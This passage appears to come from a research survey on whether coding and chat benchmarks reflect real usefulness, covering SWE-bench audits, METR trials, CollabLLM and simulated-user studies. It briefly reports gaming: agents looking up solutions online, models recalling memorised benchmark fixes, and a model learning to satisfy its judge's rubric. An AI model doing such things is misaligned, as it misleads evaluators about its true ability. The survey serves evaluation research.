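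In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply it averaged about 87% on the easiest 50. The much-quoted low scores therefore reflect the choice of tasks as much as the model, and they aren't comparable with METR's merge rates. Code that doesn't work can also score zero, so the scores don't isolate the effect of quality. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online, and notes that Cognition has since moved on to version 2.0.

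In 2026, Kadam tested 13 current models on several automatic measures of code quality. More capable models wrote code that was more secure and easier to maintain, but not more efficient. On about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a security benchmark built from real projects, leading agents still wrote code that worked but was insecure. These results suggest that the gap has narrowed in some respects as models improved, but remains in others.

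### Whether optimising for tests caused the gap

The merge study compares two ways of judging the same patches. It doesn't show why the models write code that passes tests but that maintainers reject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than GPT-5 on both test scores and quality, which suggests that high test scores don't require poor quality.

Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and discusses two training effects that might make such code longer than necessary. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher, so training on their scores encourages length. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, has a bias that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. But researchers found both effects in responses generally, and had not directly tested how either affects code quality.

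There is better evidence about the effects of optimising other automatic scores for code. In Kadam's experiments, models revised their code in response to warnings from a static analyser, a program that looks for likely faults in code without running it. The number of warnings fell, but a language model rated the resulting code lower for every model tested. For comparison, Kadam used the same amount of computing to generate several solutions and picked one with a ranking that took the analyser's results into account. Revision did better than this simpler method only in reducing the number of warnings.

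The loop also made some code less correct. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, it lowered one strong model's pass rate by 9.94 percentage points, even though each revision had to pass visible tests. The loss did not appear on programming contests held after the models were trained, so it may be specific to HumanEval+, which was probably in their training data.

Here the same model wrote the code with and without the loop, so the loop caused the differences. This is evidence that optimising one automatic score can make code worse by other measures. However, the score was an analyser's count rather than test passes, the loop revised finished code without retraining the model, and the judge was not a person. To test the explanation for METR's gap, a developer would have to train one copy of a model on test results alone and another on test results plus maintainers' judgements,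 then have maintainers review patches from both.

### Tests that reject good code

SWE-bench Verified also has errors in the other direction. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

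- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict and required details that a correct solution didn't need.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a working solution fails if it gives the function a different name. OpenAI attributes such faults to the fact that developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, rather than to judge every possible solution.

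The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, which is still well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025.

These faults affect one part of the merge study. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But it hadn't chosen those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that tests may reject valid patches more often. If so, the true merge rates are higher and the gap is smaller. This wouldn't change the finding that maintainers rejected many patches that had passed.

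OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it recalled a setting named edit_only that the tests required but the description didn't explicitly specify.

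This makes the 97% score harder to interpret. A system that fails 15 of the 500 tasks must pass at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's engineers judged faulty. One likely explanation is that the system remembers the original fixes, although an agent can sometimes guess the required names from the surrounding code.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks and estimates that about 30% are broken. Many again have tests that are too strict, but some have tests that are too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Lenient tests could let through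 the kind of patch that METR's maintainers rejected for not solving the problem.

### How long developers take with and without AI

Merge decisions are closer to what users need than test scores are, but they don't account for the developer's time. METR has studied that time in two trials, randomly deciding for each task whether the developer could use AI.

In the first study, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew. Their tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result surprised METR, partly because the best models could then already solve 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The merge study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, because many solutions that pass the tests would still need work.

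This result is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took part again, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges are consistent with AI having no effect on time.

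METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One didn't submit tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. Some developers worked on other things while an agent was running, which made their time hard to measure.

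Both trials compared work with and without AI, and neither compared models with different benchmark scores. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, but wrote in its February progress report (METR, 2026) that the new data suggest a material speed-up from more recent models.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median estimates were a 3-fold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value, depending on the wording of the question. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not have been worth doing, such as building a dashboard that a project doesn't need. Such estimates can also be badly wrong, as in the first trial, where developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

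Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the effect from the amount of code instead (Kwa, 2026). Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. From this, Kwa calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree.

The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. That may be wrong, because in one benchmark in Kadam's review, agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. If Anthropic's newer code is also more verbose, counting lines exaggerates how much more its researchers get done, and their colleagues have more to read.

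## Chat assistants rewarded for the next reply

The coding agents in METR's merge study had one attempt at each task and couldn't ask the maintainers anything. A chat assistant can ask its user questions, but its training may give it little reason to, because developers often train language models on ratings of single replies. Those ratings don't take into account what happens in the rest of the conversation.

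Suppose a user asks for a short speech for their sister's leaving party. The assistant might write one at once, assuming that the sister is leaving her job. The user explains that she is moving abroad. The second speech covers the move but lasts five minutes, so the user asks for a one-minute version, and the third speech is right. Alternatively, the assistant might first ask what the sister is leaving and how long the speech should be. Once the user answers, the first speech is right.

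| | Answering first | Asking first |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from the assistant | 3 | 2 |
| Messages from the user | 3 | 2 |
| Corrections | 2 | 0 |
| Speeches the user reads | 3 | 1 |
| User's time (1 minute per message, 2 per speech) | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |

Someone who rated only the first replies would compare a finished speech with two questions, and would probably prefer the speech. In the simple model, rating this way means assuming that the user will then accept the speech as it stands.

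Asking isn't always better. If the assistant had guessed right, the user would have spent only 3 minutes, 1 minute less than with the questions. Asking saves 5 minutes when the guess would be wrong, so with these figures it saves time on average if the chance of a wrong guess is above one in six.

### A reward for the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by the conversations it is likely to lead to. Let t be the conversation up to and including the reply, f a possible continuation and g the user's goal. The reward for the reply is an average over continuations:

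MR = E[R(t + f | g)]

R, the score for a whole conversation, has three parts:

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's rating

The task score depends on the final product, for example on whether the code passes its tests. The second part represents the user's effort and grows with the length of the conversation. The third part is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how well the assistant engages the user.

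The effort term can deduct at most 1. For code and mathematics, λ is 0.0005, so the deduction reaches this maximum at 2,000 tokens, and further text doesn't increase it. For documents, λ is 0.0001, so the deduction reaches the maximum at 10,000 tokens.

Real users can't try out several continuations of every reply, so GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Training works as follows:

1. An assistant model writes several candidate replies to the same message.
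2. For each candidate, the program simulates three continuations of up to two more turns and averages their scores.
3. It marks a high-scoring candidate as "chosen" and a lower-scoring one as "rejected", then continues the conversation from the chosen reply and repeats the process.
4. The model in training, Llama-3.1-8B, learns to imitate the chosen replies or to prefer them to the rejected ones.
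5. In the "online" versions, the model then practises further, with new simulations of its own replies.

In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply was complete code that also removed common words, which the user didn't want. The other asked about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. The task score alone gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the reward included two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher.

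### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues compared the trained model with the original Llama and with a "proactive" version, which was the original Llama instructed to ask questions. The table gives results for the main online version of CollabLLM. BLEU measures how closely a document's wording matches a reference text.

| Measure | Original | Proactive | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
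| Code: passes tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity rating (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Mathematics: tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is an average of relative improvements over the proactive version. The absolute gains are 1.8 BLEU points, 2 percentage points in code and 4 in mathematics. On the document task, the researchers also trained models on immediate rewards alone. Models whose rewards accounted for later turns did better on BLEU, length and interactivity, which is good evidence that including those turns helped, at least with this simulated user.

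However, the simulation favours an assistant that asks questions. The simulated user has instructions to start with vague or incomplete requests and to supply details when the assistant asks for them. It can also see the target document, so it always has an answer. The judge's instructions reserve the top interactivity mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". The rise from 46 to 92 therefore partly reflects the model learning to do what the judge rewards.

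### Results with people

A study tested this with 201 online workers, who each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Among CollabLLM's users, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of the original model's users. The difference of 17.6 percentage points matches the "17.6%" increase in satisfaction that the paper reports. If the three groups were of similar size, this difference is borderline statistically significant.

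The average ratings differed much less. *CollabLLM*, a research summary by Microsoft, which co-developed the method, reports gains of 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction over the better of the other two assistants, on ten-point scales. It also reports that users saved 129 seconds. According to Wu and colleagues, users spent 10.4% less time than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the proactive version. Users had to complete at least eight turns, so the study may have missed some of the time they would save by stopping as soon as the document was ready.

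These results suggest that the training helped real users a little. They don't show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead, because no one in the study used a model with the same extra training on immediate rewards.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

Developers also use simulated users to test assistants. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people do 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that normally uses a language model as the customer. They compared the people with 31 simulators, using the same service agent throughout.

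The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the tasks easier, probably because they cooperated more and gave more information at the start. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short and 49% were polite, while 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76, and people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

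The automatic judges were unreliable too. GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings for human-likeness than people did, and higher ratings for willingness to use it again. Users considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's own check, which tests whether the agent left the database in the right state. Some of these users may have been wrong, since a customer can't see the database, but the check doesn't measure their experience.

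Results also depend on the choice of simulator. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent succeeded on 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then tested 18 of these tasks with people. The agent did better than in simulation on the hardest tasks and worse on moderately difficult ones. Part of this pattern is probably a statistical artefact, because the researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty using simulated results, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when repeated.

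The differences between groups of users are harder to explain away. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results also predicted outcomes less well for the second group. A developer who tested only with a simulated customer would have missed this difference.

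Simulators can be too critical as well as too agreeable. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, disputing 49% of incorrect challenges and 21% of correct ones, compared with 24% and 19% for real users. An assistant trained with this simulator would get corrections that real users often don't make. Three other simulators reacted to challenges and endorsements much as real users did.

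More detailed descriptions of simulated users can bring automatic ratings closer to people's. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between people and nine language models, then had a simulator repeat the conversations and a language model rate the assistants. With a basic simulator, the correlation between these ratings and people's was 0.61 for mathematics tutoring and 0.55 for writing documents. Adding a profile of each user's knowledge, preferences and style raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. But the profiles came from the same conversations being simulated, so the method needs data from real users first.

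### A gain that people did not notice

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a poor simulator produces a poor assistant. The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user, the usual approach, which CollabLLM also used. Another was the same language model trained further on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers compare this further-trained simulator to the cloned cooks that Carroll and colleagues used as training partners.

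Practising with the role-played user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The researchers then had 283 people write with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with WildChat-based user vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
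| Trained with WildChat-based user vs trained with role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The 20-point gain in simulation therefore didn't detectably benefit people. The simulator was clearly the cause, because everything else stayed the same. In automatic tests, using a larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger WildChat-based simulator did.

This seems to conflict with CollabLLM's modest success with people. One possible reason is that participants here judged each reply as it appeared, which is a next-reply score given by people, while CollabLLM's users rated a finished document. A reply that asks a question might lose a side-by-side comparison even if it leads to a better document later. The two projects also used different models and judges, so this explanation is a guess.

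Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on immediate rewards, using real WildChat conversations as the context for its replies. On WildBench, an automatic benchmark of requests from real users, it beat all three assistants trained with role-played users, winning 57 to 63% of comparisons, and tied with the one trained with the WildChat-based user. WildBench scores only one reply per conversation, which favours training on immediate rewards. Still, the result suggests that training on real messages can matter more than accounting for later turns with an unrealistic simulated user.

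A simulator trained on real messages isn't good for every purpose. UserLM-8B, another simulator based on WildChat, scored only 62 on Zhou and colleagues' similarity index, lower than most general models. The researchers think such simulators struggle to follow the detailed instructions for a customer-service role.

### A replication and a theory of simulator error

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the offline version of CollabLLM with Gemma-3-4B instead of Llama. Gemma's BLEU score on documents rose from 32.2 to 33.1, which is within the variation between runs, and its accuracy in mathematics stayed at 82.3%. Llama had gained about 4 points on each task, but Gemma had less to gain in mathematics because it started with much higher accuracy.

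The paper also proves a limit on how far simulator errors can mislead a developer. Let δᵢ measure how much the simulated user's behaviour at turn i differs from a real user's. For a conversation of H turns, numbered from 0, the gap between an assistant's total reward in simulation and with real users is at most

Rₘₐₓ × Σᵢ (H − i)δᵢ

where Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward per turn. Early errors count for more because they affect all the later turns. If δ is the same at every turn, the limit is 15δRₘₐₓ for five turns and 55δRₘₐₓ for ten. This is a worst case, and the actual gap may be much smaller.

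Training Gemma with a basic simulator raised its accuracy in mathematics to 89.3% but cut its document score to 26.1. Gemma reached 91.5% and 34.6 with a simulator that Wang and colleagues had trained to be more realistic. However, that simulator was trained on data from a larger language model playing the user, and the "human" reference in the tests was also a model. The experiments therefore show that the choice of simulator matters, but not that the second simulator behaved more like real people.

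### When questions slow people down

A model trained to ask clarifying questions can ask too many. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%, so it asked for unnecessary clarification on more than a quarter of them. In the writing study, one user complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. A user of the proactive version said it "asked me the same questions over and over".

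Newer methods try to teach a model when to ask as well as what to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question for how well it draws out the missing fact, and adds a final bonus that depends on whether the model was right to ask. *SpeakRL* (2025) also rewards the timing and content of questions, and reports that more tasks succeeded, with shorter conversations. Asking can help a lot when a request leaves out many details. In *SWEET-RL* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B completed 6.9% of tasks when it had to answer immediately and 22.4% when it could first talk to a simulated user.

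Deducting reward for each question an assistant asks can change which method looks best. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), one method that asked questions was right 78.2% of the time, and a method that never asked was right 79.2% of the time. After the deductions, the method that asked had a reward of 0.486, compared with 0.584 for the one that didn't. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that deducts reward for extra turns, also found that models rank differently by success rate than by reward after deductions. These deductions are still estimates of how much a question burdens a person.

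Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by recommending an installation date after the deadline.

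People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking its answers, asked for fewer changes and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss a mistake when it concerned a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. The answers they received also took account of their preferences, so the study can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a more personal answer.

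The faulty answers were part of the experiment's design, so the study doesn't show that questions lead to worse decisions overall. A good question might prevent more mistakes than it causes people to miss. But the result is a warning against using satisfaction as the reward, because satisfaction rose while people missed more errors.

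## Whether people do better with models that score higher

Most of the experiments with chat assistants compared versions of one model that were trained differently. People choosing an assistant usually pick from several finished models, often with only benchmark scores to compare them. A few research groups have tested whether those scores are a good guide by giving people models of different strength, mostly at random. Random assignment shows how the choice of model affects people, but not which part of a model's training made the difference.

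### Four early models and five tasks

In their 2022 study, Lee and colleagues compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with Jumbo, a model from AI21 Labs. TextDavinci and Davinci were large, and TextBabbage was much smaller. OpenAI had trained TextDavinci and TextBabbage, but not Davinci, to follow instructions. People used the models for conversation, multiple-choice questions, crosswords, summaries and metaphors, and the researchers recorded 1,015 sessions.

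Their framework, HALIE, sorts measurements along three dimensions:

- The target is either the finished output or the process of producing it, including the user's queries and edits.
- The perspective is either the user's or that of a third party who didn't take part.
- The criterion is either quality or preference, since people may enjoy a model that isn't the most accurate.

These make eight combinations, and ordinary benchmarks cover only one, a third party's measure of the quality of the output. The table shows some results for three of the tasks.

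| Model | Questions right with help | Crossword letters right | Crossword helpfulness (out of 5) | Summaries consistent with the source | Words edited per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69% | 63% | 3.1 | 65% | 12.4 |
| TextBabbage | 52% | 47% | 2.3 | 89% | 16.3 |
| Davinci | 48% | 55% | 1.9 | 57% | 14.2 |
| Jumbo | 54% | 56% | 2.2 | 56% | 15.1 |

In the multiple-choice task, 342 people answered half of their questions with a model's help. TextDavinci's users did best overall and needed the fewest queries. In two of the five subjects, the models ranked differently on their own than they did with users. On nutrition, TextBabbage had the lowest accuracy alone, but its users tied with TextDavinci's for the best results. On US foreign policy, Davinci did best alone and Jumbo worst, but Jumbo's users did better than Davinci's. Lee and colleagues note that most of their results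 showed no such reversal. Each subject also had only six questions, so one or two unusual questions could have produced either reversal.

In the crossword task, users' opinions of the models did not match their results. The 350 players got the fewest letters right with TextBabbage, yet rated it slightly more helpful than Davinci or Jumbo. They rated TextDavinci the most helpful on all five puzzles, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one. On another puzzle, players did worse with both models trained to follow instructions. The researchers suspect that players believed errors that sounded fluent and confident. When one player asked who won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage produced the wrong answer, "The United States".

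For the summaries, 39 people corrected the models' drafts. Separate readers judged TextBabbage's drafts by far the most consistent with the source documents, but the people making corrections edited them the most. TextBabbage mostly copied passages, which makes factual errors unlikely. Its users added an average of 12.5 words to each draft, compared with 7.4 for TextDavinci's users, so they probably felt that something was missing. The program also gave each model the user's earlier corrections. As a session went on, people edited TextDavinci's drafts less and TextBabbage's more, which a test of single summaries can't detect.

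### Programmers with seven assistants

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 people, mostly computer science students, write code for 35 minutes. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of seven assistants. Three suggested code as the person typed, and four answered questions in a chat window. Both kinds used GPT-3.5 and two sizes of CodeLlama, but GPT-4o was available only in chat.

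People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. In the table, the times combine both kinds of assistant.

| Model | Change in time per task | Typed suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | −60 seconds | – | – |

Only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks people finished. Still, the three models with higher benchmark scores all seem to have saved time, unlike the lowest-scoring model.

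A larger gain in score sometimes came with a smaller gain in speed. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, the chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster. GPT-4o's users were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5's. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that higher scores may bring little practical benefit beyond a certain point.

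The evidence for such a plateau is weak, because each assistant had only about 25 to 35 users. The 95% range for the first speed-up is 3% to 39%, and the range for the second is 11% slower to 25% faster, so the two could easily be equal. The researchers also tested GPT-4o later than the other models, without random assignment.

The benefit also depended on the kind of task. People using AI took 26% less time on data-handling tasks and 17% less on editing existing code, but 11% more on algorithmic problems. Those problems came from HumanEval, so people seem to have gained least on the kind of problem the benchmark contains.

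How often people accepted a model's suggestions didn't predict how productive they were with it. They accepted CodeLlama-34b's suggestions least often, and some complained that the suggestions were unrelated to their code, but they worked faster with it than with CodeLlama-7b. Whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later was a better guide to productivity. People kept code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b more often than code from CodeLlama-7b.

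### Translators, consultants and managers

Larger studies have found clearer benefits from stronger models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. The study compared models by the computing power used to train them; models trained with more tend to score higher on benchmarks. For each tenfold increase in computing power, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

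*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested 13 models with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time people took per task by about 8%. Access to any model raised the average grade of their work from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7, but stronger models didn't raise it further, even though the models' own work improved with computing power.

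Merali concludes that people stopped once their work was good enough. The payment scheme may have encouraged them to stop, since every grade from 5 to 7 earned the same bonus. But the average grade was well below 5, so many participants could have earned more by doing better work. Participants used a plain text chat, and AI helped much less with tasks that required other software. Current agents can operate such software themselves, so they might produce different results.

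### How people narrow the gap between models

In Riedl and Weidmann's 2026 analysis, people gained only somewhat more from GPT-4o than from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Although the analysis is recent, it covers old models because its data came from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025).

Chang and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 points higher than Llama's when the models worked alone. When people used the models, the lead fell to 9 points, or to 5 if people had to try each question themselves first. The conversations suggest two reasons. People often left out part of the question, so the models had less information than when they worked alone. People also caught some of the models' mistakes, which helped Llama more because it made more of them. In mathematics, GPT-4o was less accurate with people than alone, while Llama's accuracy didn't fall.

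A model's accuracy on a question also poorly predicted how well people would answer it with the model's help. The correlation was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if people with AI had been as likely to get each question right as the AI alone.

Part of the mismatch came from the way developers usually test models, which is to let them reply only with the letter of an answer. Scores from these tests differed from people's accuracy with AI by an average of 21 points. The difference fell to 10 points when the models could reply freely, as they do in a chat. Developers can therefore make the score of a model tested alone more informative by allowing free replies, without recruiting human participants.

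Riedl and Weidmann also estimate that people switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 12% of questions with Llama and 9% with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, most of this harm occurred even though its advice was correct, so making the model more accurate wouldn't remove it.

Some people were consistently better at working with AI than others, and this skill was only moderately related to how well they did alone (a correlation of 0.34). People whose messages took account of what the AI knew and could do performed better with it, but no better alone. This link is observational and may partly reflect that well-written questions get better answers.

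The researchers applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation but couldn't ask it anything. People did worse with the AI than alone on every question it got wrong. So a model's accuracy probably matters more when people can only accept or reject its answer, as with the classifiers discussed earlier, than when they can question it.

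### Quality and effort

Two people can produce equally good work with an AI after very different amounts of effort. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, combine quality and effort in one measure of how productive a session was:

P = z(Q) − z(C)

Q is a language model's rating of the quality of the finished work. C is the effort the interaction takes, measured as the user's tokens plus half of the AI's tokens. The AI's tokens count for half because reading is usually faster than writing. z converts each figure into standard deviations above or below the average for that task. If Q and C are both one standard deviation above average, P is 0, the same as for an average session.

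The formula resembles the simple model's V(y), which also subtracts a downside from a benefit. But P only compares sessions of the same task, so it can't show whether the person would have been better off without AI.

Imai and colleagues analysed sessions in which people planned trips, worked with tables, summarised related research or made charts. The trip plans with the highest quality rating took between 854 and 60,324 tokens, a 70-fold difference. Longer interactions correlated with better research summaries (0.55) but worse charts (−0.48). A fixed penalty for length, like the one in CollabLLM's reward, might therefore suit charts better than research summaries.

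Users' ratings seldom reflected this cost. Among sessions of similar quality, only one of six kinds of rating, satisfaction, clearly fell as cost rose. People who made charts were more confident in their work after higher-cost sessions.

The researchers also compared the most and least productive quarters of sessions. The AI probed or asked for clarification in 44% of its turns in the most productive sessions and 27% in the least productive. The researchers conclude that agents should clarify early so that users have less to correct later. However, the AI probed or asked for clarification about 1.8 times per session in both groups, and the share was higher in productive sessions because they were shorter. The formula gives shorter sessions higher scores, so this pattern is weak evidence that the questions made people more productive.

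### Two ways to judge a team

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation. A g of 0.5 means one group's average is half a standard deviation higher.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% range −0.39 to −0.07). In the second comparison, g was −0.27 for decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creating content. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but the figure for creating content was based on only 34 results and was not significantly above zero.

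Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people and AI can divide creative work, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, both made the whole decision and the person then chose between the answers. People may choose well only if they are good at the task themselves. Two of the paper's examples, from the same earlier experiment, illustrate this:

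| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over people alone | Difference from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. It improved people's accuracy more on hotel reviews, but only on the bird task did people working with the AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone.

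The wider results follow the same pattern. When the AI was better than people alone, teams did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54) but much better than people alone (g = 0.74). A stronger AI can thus help people more, even though the team is less likely to beat it. If a team does worse than its AI alone, and quality is all that matters, it may be better to let the AI do the task. This doesn't mean that people would do better with a weaker AI, and to find that out, researchers have to compare how people do with each model on the same task.

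Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents for a new review, *AutoAnalysis*, of experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both measures. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage themselves.

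### How to design an interactive evaluation

A study that compares two models as assistants needs people to do the same tasks with each model. To calculate how much each model helps, researchers also need results for people working alone. To see whether a person and a model together do better than either alone, they also need results for each model by itself.

Lee and colleagues recommend first specifying what the user and the model can each do, then building the interface and choosing measures from HALIE's three dimensions. They suggest a small pilot study if nobody knows how people will approach the task. They count a study as interactive only if people can influence the model's output. This would exclude METR's merge study, where maintainers judged finished patches.

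The tasks should leave the person something to do. For their programming study, Mozannar and colleagues chose tasks that no model could solve perfectly, so that people couldn't simply accept every suggestion. The assistants received the task description only if the programmer typed it in, because real assistants often lack an exact description of what their users want.

Participants also need a reason to try, so Chang and colleagues paid them $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Researchers must then decide whether to tell people which answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most studies overlooked ways to help people learn, such as this kind of feedback. AI explanations were associated with better team results in studies that gave people feedback and worse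 results in studies that didn't. This compares different studies, so it doesn't prove that feedback caused the difference, but people who never see the right answers have little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

Payments to participants are modest by the standards of AI development. The programming study gave each participant a $15 gift card, or about $3,600 in total. Paying the 650 people in Chang and colleagues' main study would have cost roughly $4,000. Merali paid professionals $15 to $30 per task, so one task each for 500 people would cost between $7,500 and $15,000. Experts then had to grade the work. These figures leave out researchers' time, recruitment fees and the cost of building the interface.

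Testing with people gets expensive quickly when two models perform similarly. Completion times in the programming study had a standard deviation of about 150 seconds. With that much variation, researchers would need nearly 400 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 30-second difference. At $15 per person, comparing two models would cost about $12,000, and the result might be out of date when the next version appears.

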